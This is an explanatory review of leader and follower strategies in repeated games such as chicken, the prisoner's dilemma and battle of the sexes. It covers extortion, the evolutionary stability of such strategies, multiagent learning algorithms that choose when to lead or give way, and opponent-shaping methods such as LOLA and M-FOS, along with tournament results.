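A strategy can even win every match and still die out. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a strategy that holds any partner to exactly 2 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma. It beats win-stay-lose-shift, averaging about 2.45 points a round against it. But two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two copies of the other strategy earn only 2 each. Under replicator dynamics, win-stay-lose-shift took over whether the other strategy started at 10% or 90% of the population. Simulations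 with 1,024 players gave much the same result.

Adami and Hintze also found that a strategy of this type can disappear without losing to any particular rival. Their example does slightly better than one generous cooperator in direct competition, but when they let strategies mutate, it evolved into that cooperator because small changes to its probabilities destroyed its power over its partners.

### Why small populations favour leaders

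The formula assumes a population large enough to ignore the fact that players don't play themselves. In a small population, this fact matters a good deal, because a leader has one fewer leader and one more follower to meet than a follower does. In chicken with memoryless followers, Bullies in a population of M players outscore followers when there are fewer than 2M/3 + 1 Bullies. With 300 players, the added 1 hardly changes the threshold. With five or fewer players, Bullies always outscore the remaining followers, so they can take over completely.

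Suppose a population has four Bullies and one follower, and everyone plays everyone else. The follower gets 1.5 in every match. Each Bully gets 1 against each of the other three Bullies and 3.5 against the follower, an average of 1.625. If players copy whoever earns the most, the follower becomes a Bully and everyone's average payoff falls to 1. The switch lowers that player's average by 0.5 and each of the others' by 0.625.

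Hilbe and colleagues found the same effect with extortion. A single win-stay-lose-shift player in a population of M meets M − 1 extortioners and gains a little from each. Each extortioner gains χ times as much, but from only one partner, so the single player earns more than each extortioner if M is greater than 1 + χ. When Hilbe and colleagues let players use any strategy with one round of memory, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, up to about ten players with their settings.

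*From extortion to generosity* (2013) reports the same pattern and finds that evolving populations spend an unusually large amount of time near generous strategies, which reward cooperation without demanding the larger share of the payoff.

How players change their strategies can matter as much as how many of them there are. In the example with four Bullies, a player that considered only its own payoff would remain a follower, because 1.5 is better than 1. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) compared two ways of changing strategy in a prisoner's dilemma where players interact only with their neighbours. Extortion died out when players imitated neighbours. When they chose whatever would improve their own payoff, it could survive alongside four other strategies, provided that the temptation to defect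 was large or that some players had many more neighbours than others.

### When leaders and followers come from different groups

Leaders don't clash with other leaders in their own group if they only meet members of another group, such as buyers who deal only with sellers. If two groups play chicken with each other, leading pays in one group as long as fewer than two thirds of the other group lead. It is no longer stable for two thirds of both groups to lead. If one group gets slightly more leaders, following becomes more attractive in the other, which makes leading more attractive in the first. Eventually one group consists entirely of Bullies and the other entirely of followers. There are then no clashes, but the Bullies get 3.5 a round and the followers get 1.5.

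Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts playing the prisoner's dilemma with the smaller organisms that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the hosts evolved more slowly, they came to extort the organisms and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

The hosts benefited from adapting slowly because extortion is the best strategy only against a partner that is still adapting. Once the partner always cooperates, defecting every time pays more. A group that adapted quickly would start defecting, and its partners would then stop cooperating.

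In chicken, however, whether being slow helps depends on where the groups start. If nearly everyone in both groups leads, the faster group switches to following first and the slower one keeps its leaders. If hardly anyone leads at the start, the faster group gets more leaders first, and the slower group ends up following.

### Recognition, mistakes and time to learn

The threshold formula assumes that leaders treat all partners alike. Adami and Hintze instead gave their strategy a tag that let it recognise and cooperate with its own kind, while treating everyone else as before. Against unconditional defectors, the tagged strategy takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population and dies out if it starts with less. If its rivals can also recognise and cooperate with each other, it needs more than 69%. This kind of leadership pays only when it is already common, which is the reverse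 of the pattern in chicken.

Recognition would help Bullies in chicken even if it often failed. If two Bullies recognise each other and cooperate in a share r of their matches, and clash in the rest, they average 1 + 2r. That is at least as much as a follower gets from a Bully once r reaches a quarter. Leading would then pay however common Bullies were, and they would eventually take over the population. With perfect recognition, they would earn 3 each. But a player that copied the tag Bullies use to recognise each other, and then defected, would get 3.5 from every Bully it fooled. Adami and Hintze therefore expect an arms race between recognition and imitation, so any advantage from tags may be brief.

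Mistakes hurt Godfathers more than Bullies. If players occasionally make the wrong move, two Godfathers average only 2.25 in a long game of chicken, while a follower that keeps trying to cooperate can still earn close to 3 from a Godfather. Bully then outscores Godfather when followers outnumber Godfathers by about two and a half to one, compared with four to one without mistakes. Followers can also invade a population of Godfathers, so the more prosperous of the two stable states is no longer stable.

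Leading also pays less when followers take longer to learn. Suppose a follower defects against Bully for a fifth of the match before it gives way. Bully's average falls from 3.5 to 3, and the threshold falls from 67% to 56%. If the follower needs 40% of the match, Bully averages 2.5, no more than a follower averages against another follower, and leading no longer pays more than following, whatever the share of leaders. This fits the tournaments of two-by-two games, where Bully placed higher in longer matches.

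A player may have reason to lead even when partners change every round, though this seems to be the exception, because a partner who learns from the leader soon moves on to someone else. Schipper notes a 1997 example by the economist Glenn Ellison in which one player's influence spreads from partner to partner and may even grow with the size of the population. Schipper leaves open how far the theorem extends to such populations.

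McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied the effect of time by letting learning rules evolve. Their selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps any that raise its own payoff. A learner using the alternative rule tries to raise the players' combined payoff when they earn similar amounts, and to reduce the difference when they don't. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. If one player used the alternative rule, they nearly always cooperated.

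The player with the alternative rule behaves like a fair leader. It starts to cooperate conditionally and accepts a lower payoff until cooperating becomes the selfish learner's best response. McAvoy and colleagues found that this benefits the leader only if there is enough time. When players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies, evolution favoured selfish learning. When learning rules changed more slowly, the alternative rule regularly invaded. A leader judged too early has lost payoff by teaching and hasn't yet gained from the learner's cooperation.

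Finally, the formula assumes that each player keeps one role for the whole match. In chicken, the settled population is two thirds Bullies and one third memoryless followers. Suppose a newcomer defects like a Bully, but gives way if its partner is still defecting after a tenth of the match. If followers give way sooner, the newcomer gets about 3.5 from each follower and 1.45 from each Bully. It averages about 2.13, while everyone else earns 1.83. So a player that can switch from leading to following can invade a mix that is stable when roles are fixed.

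## Can an algorithm tell when to lead and when to give way?

An algorithm can start as a leader and give way if leading fails, but it needs a rule for how long to keep trying. Researchers have built several algorithms with different rules. Against a follower or a stubborn leader, the rule mainly affects how much the algorithm loses while it finds out what its partner is doing. When two algorithms that can give way meet, their rules can also determine which one gets the better outcome.

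### Leading for a trial period

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), designed an algorithm called Manipulator that gives leading a fixed trial. It works in four steps:

1. It leads for a set number of rounds, using a version of Godfather that randomises its own half of the target. It tries every action now and then to see how the other player responds.
2. It keeps leading for a second set period. If its average payoff is below the target, it has a fixed chance in each round of switching to the best response to what it has seen so far.
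3. It then picks a strategy for the rest of the match. If the other player seems to follow a fixed rule based on the last few rounds, it plays the best response to that rule. If not, it keeps leading if leading has paid off, and otherwise becomes a follower.
4. From then on, it switches to its security strategy whenever its average payoff falls below its security level.

Crandall's simplified version, which leads for 150 rounds, keeps the same order. So does Powers and Shoham's earlier algorithm, MetaStrategy, which leads with a Bully that can randomise. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes the shared approach as exploring, seeing how the opponent reacts, and playing safe if no best response is found.

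The order of the checks in step 3 matters because a Bully that never changes its behaviour looks like a player with a fixed rule, so the algorithm plays its best response, which is to give way. In their 2004 tests, Powers and Shoham found that MetaStrategy always gave way to the randomising Bully, even in chicken, where this gave the Bully the better outcome. That Bully earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy earned against itself.

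Manipulator had the highest average payoff in nearly every type of game in the 2005 tests, but Godfather beat it in the prisoner's dilemma and in hawk and dove, a game much like chicken. Powers and Shoham explain that Godfather sends a clearer signal because it doesn't explore, and that it waits longer for its partner to adapt. The same persistence hurt Godfather in games where a player has to adapt to its partner.

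### A leader that its own follower can learn from

Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm also leads first, but it doesn't stop at a fixed time. It plays the original Bully's action for a minimum period, then continues for as long as its average payoff stays within a small margin, ε, of what a successful Bully would earn. If the average falls below that range, it switches permanently to a follower algorithm called AWESOME.

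The minimum period must be long enough for a follower to learn. In battle of the sexes, a round in which the players fail to coordinate reduces the leader's payoff by 3 and the follower's by only 1. So for the leader to earn within 0.3 of its target, the follower must get within 0.1 of its own best payoff, and learning to play that well takes longer than learning a rough best response. Knobbout and Vreeswijk accept that their algorithm may give up too early on a slow learner.

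They also require the algorithm to be "self-teachable", meaning that its follower half can learn the best response to its leader half, and its leader half can lead its follower half. Bully and AWESOME meet this condition because Bully repeats one action and AWESOME learns the best response to any repeated action. Pairing Godfather with Littman and Stone's memoryless Q-learner would fail it in the prisoner's dilemma, because Godfather's threat doesn't work on that learner.

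Knobbout and Vreeswijk use this condition to prove that two copies of their algorithm always reach an equilibrium, provided that ε is small enough and that a Bully's payoff is at least as high as what the other player could hold it to. The proof covers three cases:

- **Both copies keep leading.** This can happen only if both are earning about what they aimed for, as two Bullies do in assurance. Neither then has a reason to change.
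- **One leads and the other follows.** Self-teachability means that each ends up playing a best response to the other.
- **Both switch to following.** Two copies of AWESOME reach an equilibrium, as its designers had already proved.

The proof doesn't establish which equilibrium they reach. In one equilibrium of battle of the sexes, both players choose at random and average 0.75 each, which is only their security level. The proof also doesn't limit how much the players can lose while both are still leading.

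### Why patience pays

The time spent on a failed attempt to lead matters when both players can switch. Suppose two players in battle of the sexes each start as a Bully and give way if the other hasn't done so after a certain number of rounds. The first will wait up to T₁ rounds and the second will wait longer, up to T₂. Both earn 0 for the first T₁ rounds. The first player then starts going to the second's favourite place, which earns the second 3 a round and the first 1.

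In a match of N rounds, the less patient player earns N − T₁ and the more patient one earns three times as much. The table shows how a player does in a 300-round match against an opponent that waits 60 rounds.

| The player's own patience | Its average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way at once | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 30 rounds | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| 59 rounds | 0.80 | 2.41 |
| 61 rounds or more | 2.40 | 0.80 |

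Waiting 61 rounds instead of 59 triples the player's payoff. Waiting 30 rounds is worse than not waiting at all, because the player earns nothing during the clash and then gives way anyway. A player should therefore either outlast its opponent or give way immediately. If the match has N rounds and the opponent waits T₂ of them, outlasting it earns 3(N − T₂) and giving way at once earns N, so outlasting is better when T₂ is less than two thirds of N.

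If designers know how patient rival algorithms are, each has a reason to make their own slightly more patient. In a 300-round match, this continues until one algorithm is prepared to wait 200 rounds, and then its rival does best to give way at once. The designers are then playing a game of chicken over patience. If they don't know how patient their rivals are, they face a war of attrition like the one in Abreu and Gul's model.

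Equal patience can be even worse. Suppose both players wait 60 rounds and then switch to fictitious play. Each has seen the other go to its own favourite place 60 times, so each now goes to the other's favourite, and they miss each other again. After about 20 more rounds, their tallies lead both back to their own favourites at the same time, and they keep switching in step. Unless something breaks the symmetry, they earn 0 for the whole match.

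Two copies of the same algorithm will often be equally patient. Crandall's Manipulators, for instance, all lead for 150 rounds, although they then switch to a follower that makes some random moves, which can break the tie. The random switch in step 2 of Powers and Shoham's design can also break the tie, though they don't give this as a reason for including it. If each player has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching in each round, the chance that both first switch in the same round is only about 1 in 2,000. The remaining leader must then detect its success before it switches too. If it judges itself on the last 100 rounds, it has up to a 10% chance of switching before its average fully recovers.

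How a leader measures its success therefore matters as well as how long it waits. Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm uses its average payoff over the whole match. Suppose two copies play each other, and the first stops leading at round 100 while the second is due to check its payoff at round 150. By then the second has earned 3 a round for 50 rounds, but its overall average is only 1, so it stops leading even though the first has already given way. With ε set at 0.3, the second would have to wait ten times as long as the first before its average was high enough for it to keep leading.

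### Keeping accounts of guilt

Crandall and Goodrich objected that a leader with a trial period never considers both roles at once. Their algorithm, SPaM, gives each action two scores in every round. The teaching score measures how well the action encourages the other player to keep to a fair target. The earning score is SPaM's expected payoff from the action. SPaM nearly always chooses the action with the highest earning score among those with a teaching score of at least zero. In a small share of rounds, it ignores the teaching score or moves at random.

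The teaching score depends on guilt, which is roughly how much a player has gained by departing from the target. If the other player is innocent, only SPaM's part of the target has a positive score. If the other player is guilty, an action scores well when it is expected to take back enough of the gain. When several punishments would work, SPaM picks the one that reduces its own payoff least.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperating SPaM gets 5, 2 more than the target. SPaM then defects until the partner cooperates. In that round the partner gets 0, 3 less than the target. This loss more than cancels its gain, so both players return to cooperating.

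SPaM, unlike Godfather++, also has a simple way to handle targets that involve taking turns. It stays at each step of the cycle until both players have played that step. If two copies start one step apart in battle of the sexes, a single random move can bring them together at one player's favourite place. That moves one copy on to the step where the other is waiting, and they can soon start taking turns.

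But SPaM's rules don't let it give way to Bully. In chicken, Bully defects in the first round while SPaM cooperates, which earns Bully 0.5 more than the target would. SPaM then defects to punish it. A guilty player can clear its guilt only by playing its part of the target, and Bully never does, so SPaM keeps defecting in nearly every round. Both earn about 1. SPaM could get 1.5 by cooperating, and its earning score would favour this, but its teaching score rules it out.

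Crandall and Goodrich tested SPaM against copies of itself and two learning algorithms. Against each of these partners, SPaM earned more than either learner did in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. It also earned more in a third game, although it often needed two rounds of punishment there and its partners, which remembered only one round, couldn't fully recognise the punishment. These results show that SPaM is a good teacher, but all of its partners could adapt to it, so they don't show whether it can tell when teaching is hopeless.

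### Lowering aspirations

Crandall later took a different approach with S++, which chooses from a menu of ready-made strategies, called experts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the menu has four leaders, each with its own target, and eight followers. The followers include the security strategy, a learner that plays a best response, and several that go along with a particular target.

S++ gives each expert a "potential", which is the payoff it could reasonably hope for. A leader's potential is what it would earn if the other player gave its best response. A follower that goes along with a target has a potential only if the other player seems to be offering that target. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, which starts at the highest potential on the menu, and then it repeats these steps:

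1. It rules out every expert whose potential is below its aspiration.
2. It follows one of the remaining experts until some pair of actions has come up twice.
3. It moves its aspiration towards the average payoff it has just received, by about 1% for each round played.
4. It keeps the same expert if the payoff met its aspiration. If not, it may switch to another at random, and a bigger shortfall makes switching more likely.

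As safeguards, S++ also plays its security strategy if its total payoff falls too far below what that strategy guarantees, and it keeps using its best-response learner if that learner has earned at least as much as every other available expert.

In chicken, S++ starts with an aspiration of 3.5, the payoff of a successful Bully. If every round ends in mutual defection, its aspiration falls to 3 after 23 rounds, when it can try for mutual cooperation, and to 1.5 after 161 rounds, when it can give way. In a real match this usually takes longer, because S++ sometimes cooperates and gets 1.5 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

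S++ is therefore also a patient leader, and the more slowly its aspiration falls, the more patient it is. But its aspiration falls far enough to allow a fair compromise long before it falls far enough to allow giving in, which makes a contest over patience less harsh. Suppose two copies meet in chicken and one lowers its aspiration more slowly than the other. If both keep defecting, the slower copy's aspiration would have to fall about seven times as slowly to still rule out mutual cooperation when the faster copy's allowed giving way. With a smaller difference, both have a chance to settle on mutual cooperation first.

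An algorithm with high aspirations starts slowly against a stubborn leader. Crandall gave the same system of aspirations to three other algorithms, including one called EEE, which mostly repeats whichever expert has performed best. Over the first 100 rounds against Bully, ordinary EEE did better than the version with aspirations, because the experts that do best against Bully often have low potential. The version with aspirations improved quickly once its aspiration had fallen far enough to let it use those experts.

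### In sequence or in parallel

The four designs differ in when they stop leading and whether they can start again.

| Design | Stops leading when | Can lead again later? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | Its trial ends and its partner seems predictable or leading hasn't paid | No |
| Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm | Its average falls too low after a minimum period | No |
| SPaM | Only in occasional rounds | It leads throughout |
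| S++ | Its payoff disappoints and it picks a follower | Yes |

Crandall argues that it is better to keep evaluating several roles, as S++ does, than to try them in a fixed order. An algorithm with a fixed order can't correct a bad decision to stop leading, and if it has only one leader strategy it can't make a more modest offer. Crandall's main evidence is the tournament in which algorithms misjudged each other's payoffs, where S++ lost much less than the Manipulators did.

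That comparison can't show whether the order in which the algorithms try roles caused the result, because S++ also has more leader strategies to choose from. A version of Manipulator that tried several targets in sequence would be a fairer test, and might also have performed well despite the errors.

Trying many roles can also be harmful. Crandall tested four algorithms against twelve partners in ten games. When the algorithms chose freely from the full menu, they changed behaviour so often in the early rounds that their partners had trouble adapting. Crandall measured how much less each algorithm earned than it would have by using its best expert from the start, taking into account how the partner would have reacted. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, adding aspirations cut this shortfall to below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds for all four. The main benefit came from trying a few promising experts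 at a time, and the two protective rules usually made little difference.

A fixed trial period also gives the other player time to learn. Crandall ran each expert separately in the game of chicken against S, the simpler algorithm on which S++ is based. One expert had earned the most after 100 rounds, but a different one had earned the most after 1,000. An algorithm that drops a leader after a few bad rounds may never find out that its partner was about to give way.

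A fixed sequence also makes it easier to prove guarantees. Powers and Shoham prove that Manipulator has three properties, each with high probability and to within a small margin:

- **Targeted optimality:** it earns as much as the best response against any partner whose behaviour depends only on the last k rounds.
- **Compatibility:** two copies earn at least as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
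- **Safety:** it earns at least its security level against anyone.

The first guarantee can take a long time to apply. The learning period depends on the number of joint actions raised to the power k, where k is the number of rounds the partner remembers. In a two-by-two game, this figure is 4 if the partner remembers one round and 1,024 if it remembers five. If the partner also responds to its own past moves and plays some actions only 1% of the time, the figure is 100 times larger.

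An algorithm also cannot identify some partners without doing damage. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma either always cooperates or cooperates until the algorithm defects and then defects forever. The only way to tell which is to defect, and that permanently ends cooperation with the second type. Powers and Shoham either exclude such partners or judge the algorithm only on what it can still earn after exploring.

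Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, wrote that PCM(A), an extension of Manipulator, was the only algorithm they knew of that had all three properties against adaptive partners in any repeated game. By comparison, Crandall guarantees only that S++ will earn at least its security level in the long run. Under a further result, S++ will either do as well as its best expert could or keep that expert available, but this requires a setting that Crandall didn't use in the tests.

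Manipulator's stronger guarantees don't cover a clash between two different switching leaders. Compatibility applies only to identical copies, and targeted optimality doesn't apply to a partner that bases its decisions on its average payoff over a long match. Only the safety guarantee applies, and in battle of the sexes it ensures 0.75 a round, less than the 1 a player would get by giving way immediately.

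No design can close this gap for every possible partner. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers a learner, Alice, who chooses among experts, and a partner, Bob, who reacts to her choices. If Alice eventually settles on one expert, she may miss a better one. If she always switches eventually, Bob can withhold each expert's true payoff until she has stayed with it longer than she ever does. Crandall describes a similar partner that keeps cooperating after round 100 only if the player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. These partners are contrived, but they show that a rule for choosing roles can be good only for the kinds of partner its designer expects.

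### Choosing roles in more complex games

*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2015) extended the menu of experts to games in which each round has several stages and early moves affect later ones. In one such game, two players share a limited electricity supply over a day. Each has one especially valuable task that it can complete only if the other limits its own use at the right time. If they try to use too much at once, the power fails.

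The menu has up to five leaders. One aims for an even-handed outcome, two aim for the outcome that is best for one player while still giving the other its security level, and the others aim for outcomes in between. The followers include one for each target, a learner, and the security strategy.

Crandall added a third type of expert, called preventative, because punishment doesn't work on learners that don't remember earlier rounds. A preventative expert tries to make a deviation unprofitable before it happens. Crandall's algorithm includes one, Bouncer, which predicts the other player's moves and acts to keep the two players' payoffs as equal as possible, regardless of how high its own payoff is.

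The table gives each algorithm's average payoff over 500 rounds against all the others, in the electricity game, a multi-stage prisoner's dilemma and a game about sharing coloured blocks. MEGA is Crandall's name for the method that builds the menu. Exp3 is an older algorithm for choosing among options, and FolkEgal is a leader that always aims for the even-handed outcome.

| Algorithm | Electricity | Prisoner's dilemma | Blocks |
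|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA with S++ | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
| MEGA with Exp3 | 19.35 | 9.63 | 17.68 |
| FolkEgal | 19.35 | 10.07 | 15.98 |
| Bully | 12.08 | 9.30 | 17.60 |
| Bouncer | 9.53 | 10.82 | 10.99 |

S++ and Exp3 had the same menu, so the gap between them comes from how they chose from it. In the electricity game, S++ relied mostly on the learner and the even-handed leader, while Exp3 was still spreading its rounds across the whole menu. This supports Crandall's earlier finding that having many roles helps only if the algorithm can quickly narrow them down.

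The ability to switch lowers scores only slightly when two copies meet. In the electricity game, two copies of MEGA with S++ averaged 32.2 each, and two copies of FolkEgal averaged 33.3 because they start with the same fair target and don't have to search for it. But FolkEgal did much worse against weak partners because it couldn't adjust to them.

Crandall also simulated populations of these algorithms under replicator dynamics. FolkEgal was among the most widely used algorithms in short matches, and MEGA with S++ was the most widely used in long ones. An algorithm that has to discover its role needs enough rounds left to benefit from what it learns.

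## What happens when two agents try to shape each other's learning?

Two agents that try to shape each other's learning can clash as badly as two Bullies, because each relies on the other to adapt. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of chicken in which two such agents crashed in more than nine rounds out of ten. The same two agents coordinated almost perfectly in the stag hunt, a game much like assurance.

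Researchers call this kind of steering "opponent shaping". A shaper is a leader, but unlike Bully it keeps changing its behaviour, choosing the changes for their effect on the other player. It usually assumes the other player is a naive learner, which treats everyone else as a fixed part of its environment.

### LOLA: looking one step ahead

Suppose the behaviour of two players, A and B, depends on adjustable numbers, a and b. These might be the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. A naive learner works out the direction in which its payoff rises fastest, known as the gradient, and moves a small step that way:

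a ← a + δ ∇ₐ V_A(a, b)

V_A is A's average payoff and δ is its learning rate. The formula treats b as fixed, although B is learning too.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds B's next learning step to the formula:

a ← a + δ ∇ₐ V_A(a, b + η ∇_b V_B(a, b))

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the size of the step that A expects B to take. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, separates two effects of this change. A anticipates B's step by responding to the strategy B is about to adopt, and shapes that step by favouring behaviour that will push B in A's favour.

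Hutter gives the example of splitting $10. The proposer offers either an even split or a greedy one, with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. A naive responder always learns to accept the $2, because it is better than nothing. But the greedy offer pays the proposer more than an even split only if the responder accepts it more than five eighths of the time. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate takes this into account, so it sometimes learns to reject greedy offers, which gives the proposer a reason to be fair.

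According to *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022), LOLA was one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where naive learners end up defecting. It needs a lot of information to do this, including the other player's payoffs and current parameters.

### Two wrong predictions

LOLA predicts B's next step correctly only if B is a naive learner. If B also uses LOLA, each agent mispredicts the other's step, and in chicken each can predict that the other will learn to yield when neither does.

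Take the chicken payoffs from the first section, and suppose that A defects with probability x, B defects with probability y, and both adjust these probabilities after every round. A's average payoff is 3 + 0.5x − 1.5y − xy, which gives these gradients:

- for a naive learner, 0.5 − y;
- for a LOLA agent, 0.5 − y + η(1 + 2x).

A naive learner defects more when its opponent defects less than half the time, and otherwise defects less. LOLA's extra term is always positive, so a LOLA agent is always more inclined to defect than a naive learner. This works well against a naive learner. If both start by defecting half the time, the LOLA agent defects more and more while the naive learner defects less and less, and the LOLA agent ends up with a payoff of 3.5 and the naive learner with 1.5.

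Now suppose both are LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 0.25, and both defect 90% of the time. Each predicts that the other will follow the naive gradient, 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and defect less. But the other's actual gradient is −0.4 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.3, so it defects more. They end up defecting in every round and getting 1 each, like two Bullies. Any look-ahead rate above one sixth keeps them there.

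Willi and colleagues call LOLA inconsistent for this reason. They also use the word "arrogant", which earlier researchers applied to LOLA agents because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's attempts to shape it.

One possible remedy is to give each agent a correct model of the other. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that if this sequence converges, the resulting agents are consistent, meaning that each correctly predicts what the other does. But the sequence may never converge. In one simple game, the main part of the predicted step doubles with each order. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), avoids the sequence by training a pair of neural networks, one for each player's step, until the two steps are consistent with each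 other.

Correct predictions don't remove the arrogance, however. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents can still move away from outcomes where naive learners would settle, and they call this a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping. The same thing can happen in the chicken example. With look-ahead and learning rates of 0.25, consistent agents that already defect in every round still have a gradient towards defecting, though it is about a third weaker than before. Each now correctly predicts that the other is pushing too, but also that the other would push less hard in response to a harder push, and both act on this second prediction.

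Shaping can also lower the agents' combined payoff in games without a crash. In the tandem game, A chooses a number x and B chooses a number y. A gets 2x − (x + y)² and B gets 2y − (x + y)², so each wants a large number for itself and a small one for the other. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their payoffs add up to 0. If both are LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, each raises its own number, expecting the other to lower its own. They settle where x + y is about 1.31, and their payoffs add up to −0.82.

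Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a variant of LOLA by Alistair Letcher and colleagues, prevents this loss. It weakens the shaping effect wherever the full effect would reverse the direction of the rest of the formula, and removes it where naive learners would stop updating. But Hutter found that a LOLA agent can exploit an SOS agent in the tandem game. Two designers choosing between the methods therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. They do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses.

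### Early results in chicken

Experiments from 2021 and 2022 show that whether two shapers crash can depend on small details. Willi and colleagues used a version of chicken in which each player loses 100 in a crash, while a player who swerves alone loses only 1. At a high look-ahead rate, pairs of COLA agents swerved and pairs of SOS agents crashed. LOLA agents swerved if they used the exact formula, but crashed if they used the original method's simplified formula, which assumes that payoffs change in a straight line as the other player learns.

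Hutter had already found that LOLA and SOS agents crash when they use simplified formulas and high look-ahead rates. When both players are defecting, a naive learner would back off, but these agents expect the other to back off first. The safeguard in SOS doesn't help, because it protects a direction that already includes this mistaken expectation. In the worked example, anticipation alone keeps both players defecting once the look-ahead rate exceeds 1.

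The exact formula doesn't always prevent a crash. In the worked example, payoffs change in a straight line, so the exact and simplified formulas are the same. The agents in both papers adjust numbers that translate into probabilities along a curve, and for them the two formulas give different results.

Using the exact formula, Hutter studied whether designers gain by making their agents look further ahead. The agents play Chicken, in which each gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if both go straight. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. The agents can base their moves on predictions of each other's moves. The table shows the row agent's average payoff in one final game after 1,000 learning steps, when both agents use LOLA.

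| Row agent's look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. An agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 usually makes an agent with a rate of 1 yield, and earns 33 to its opponent's 9.8. But an agent with a rate of 10 loses to the same opponent by 40 to 0. Hutter explains that a low rate gives no advantage over naive learning, while an agent with a high rate relies on the other player continuing in its current direction for too long.

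A rate of 3 is the best or nearly the best choice against each of the four rates. If both designers choose it, each averages about 21, hardly more than the 20 that two naive learners average. The two agents' payoffs add up to roughly 40 in every pairing, as they would if one agent nearly always gave way, so the designers' choices mainly determine which agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 30, LOLA agents averaged between 24 and 30 in every pairing of the same four rates.

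### Learning to shape over many updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, so it can't plan to accept a loss now in return for an opponent that behaves more favourably later. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS), a method from 2022, can learn to make that trade. It trains over many trials, and in each one it plays a series of matches against a learner that updates its behaviour after every match. An outer part of M-FOS chooses how an inner part will play the next match, and training adjusts the outer part to increase the total payoff over the whole trial. M-FOS learns from experience how its behaviour affects the learner, so it doesn't need a formula for how the learner updates.

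Shaper, a later method by Akbir Khan and colleagues, combines the two parts in a single neural network whose memory carries over from match to match within a trial. This lets the network respond both to the latest moves and to how the other player has changed.

Neither method's formula contains LOLA's mistaken assumption. But a shaper trained only with naive learners can learn to rely on its opponent yielding.

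*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) also reports results for chicken, where M-FOS did well against the other methods but worse against LOLA, which tends to keep going straight whatever its opponent does. LOLA starts doing this after its first update, so an opponent has to influence it from the first match, in line with Schelling's advice to act before the other side is committed. When M-FOS could also learn how to play that match, its score against LOLA rose to 0.5, compared with −0.42 for M-MAML, another method that learns its opening behaviour.

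M-FOS's designers also prepared it for opponents like itself by gradually replacing the naive learners in training with another M-FOS agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that two agents trained this way play something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Shapers against shapers

The November 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of what happens when different shapers meet. It used five games, including a version of chicken in which both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, so the security level is 1. Each pairing played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and the agents could learn between matches.

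Lee and colleagues also entered their own method, DUOS, which uses a neural network to update an agent's behaviour after each match based on the agent's experience. DUOS has access to the other player's moves, but not to that player's payoffs or learning method. Its training partners included naive learners and copies of itself. In the main chicken tournament, it used a rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

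The table shows the row agent's average payoff per round in chicken for five of the seven entrants. The last column covers all six opponents.

| | M-FOS | Shaper | LOLA | DUOS | Naive learner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 3.91 | 1.34 |
| Shaper | 0.26 | – | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.92 | 1.35 |
| LOLA | 0.11 | 0.06 | – | 2.54 | 3.18 | 1.49 |
| DUOS | 0.11 | 0.07 | 2.44 | – | 3.51 | 1.52 |
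| Naive learner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 1.74 | – | 1.53 |

M-FOS and Shaper each got almost the full 4 points a round against the naive learner. Against each other, M-FOS got 0.06 and Shaper got 0.26. A round without a crash gives the two players at least 5 points in total, so they must have crashed in about 94% of rounds. The naive learner gave way to both of them and got 0.98 a round, nearly four times what Shaper got against M-FOS. The naive learner finished second of the seven entrants, and M-FOS finished last.

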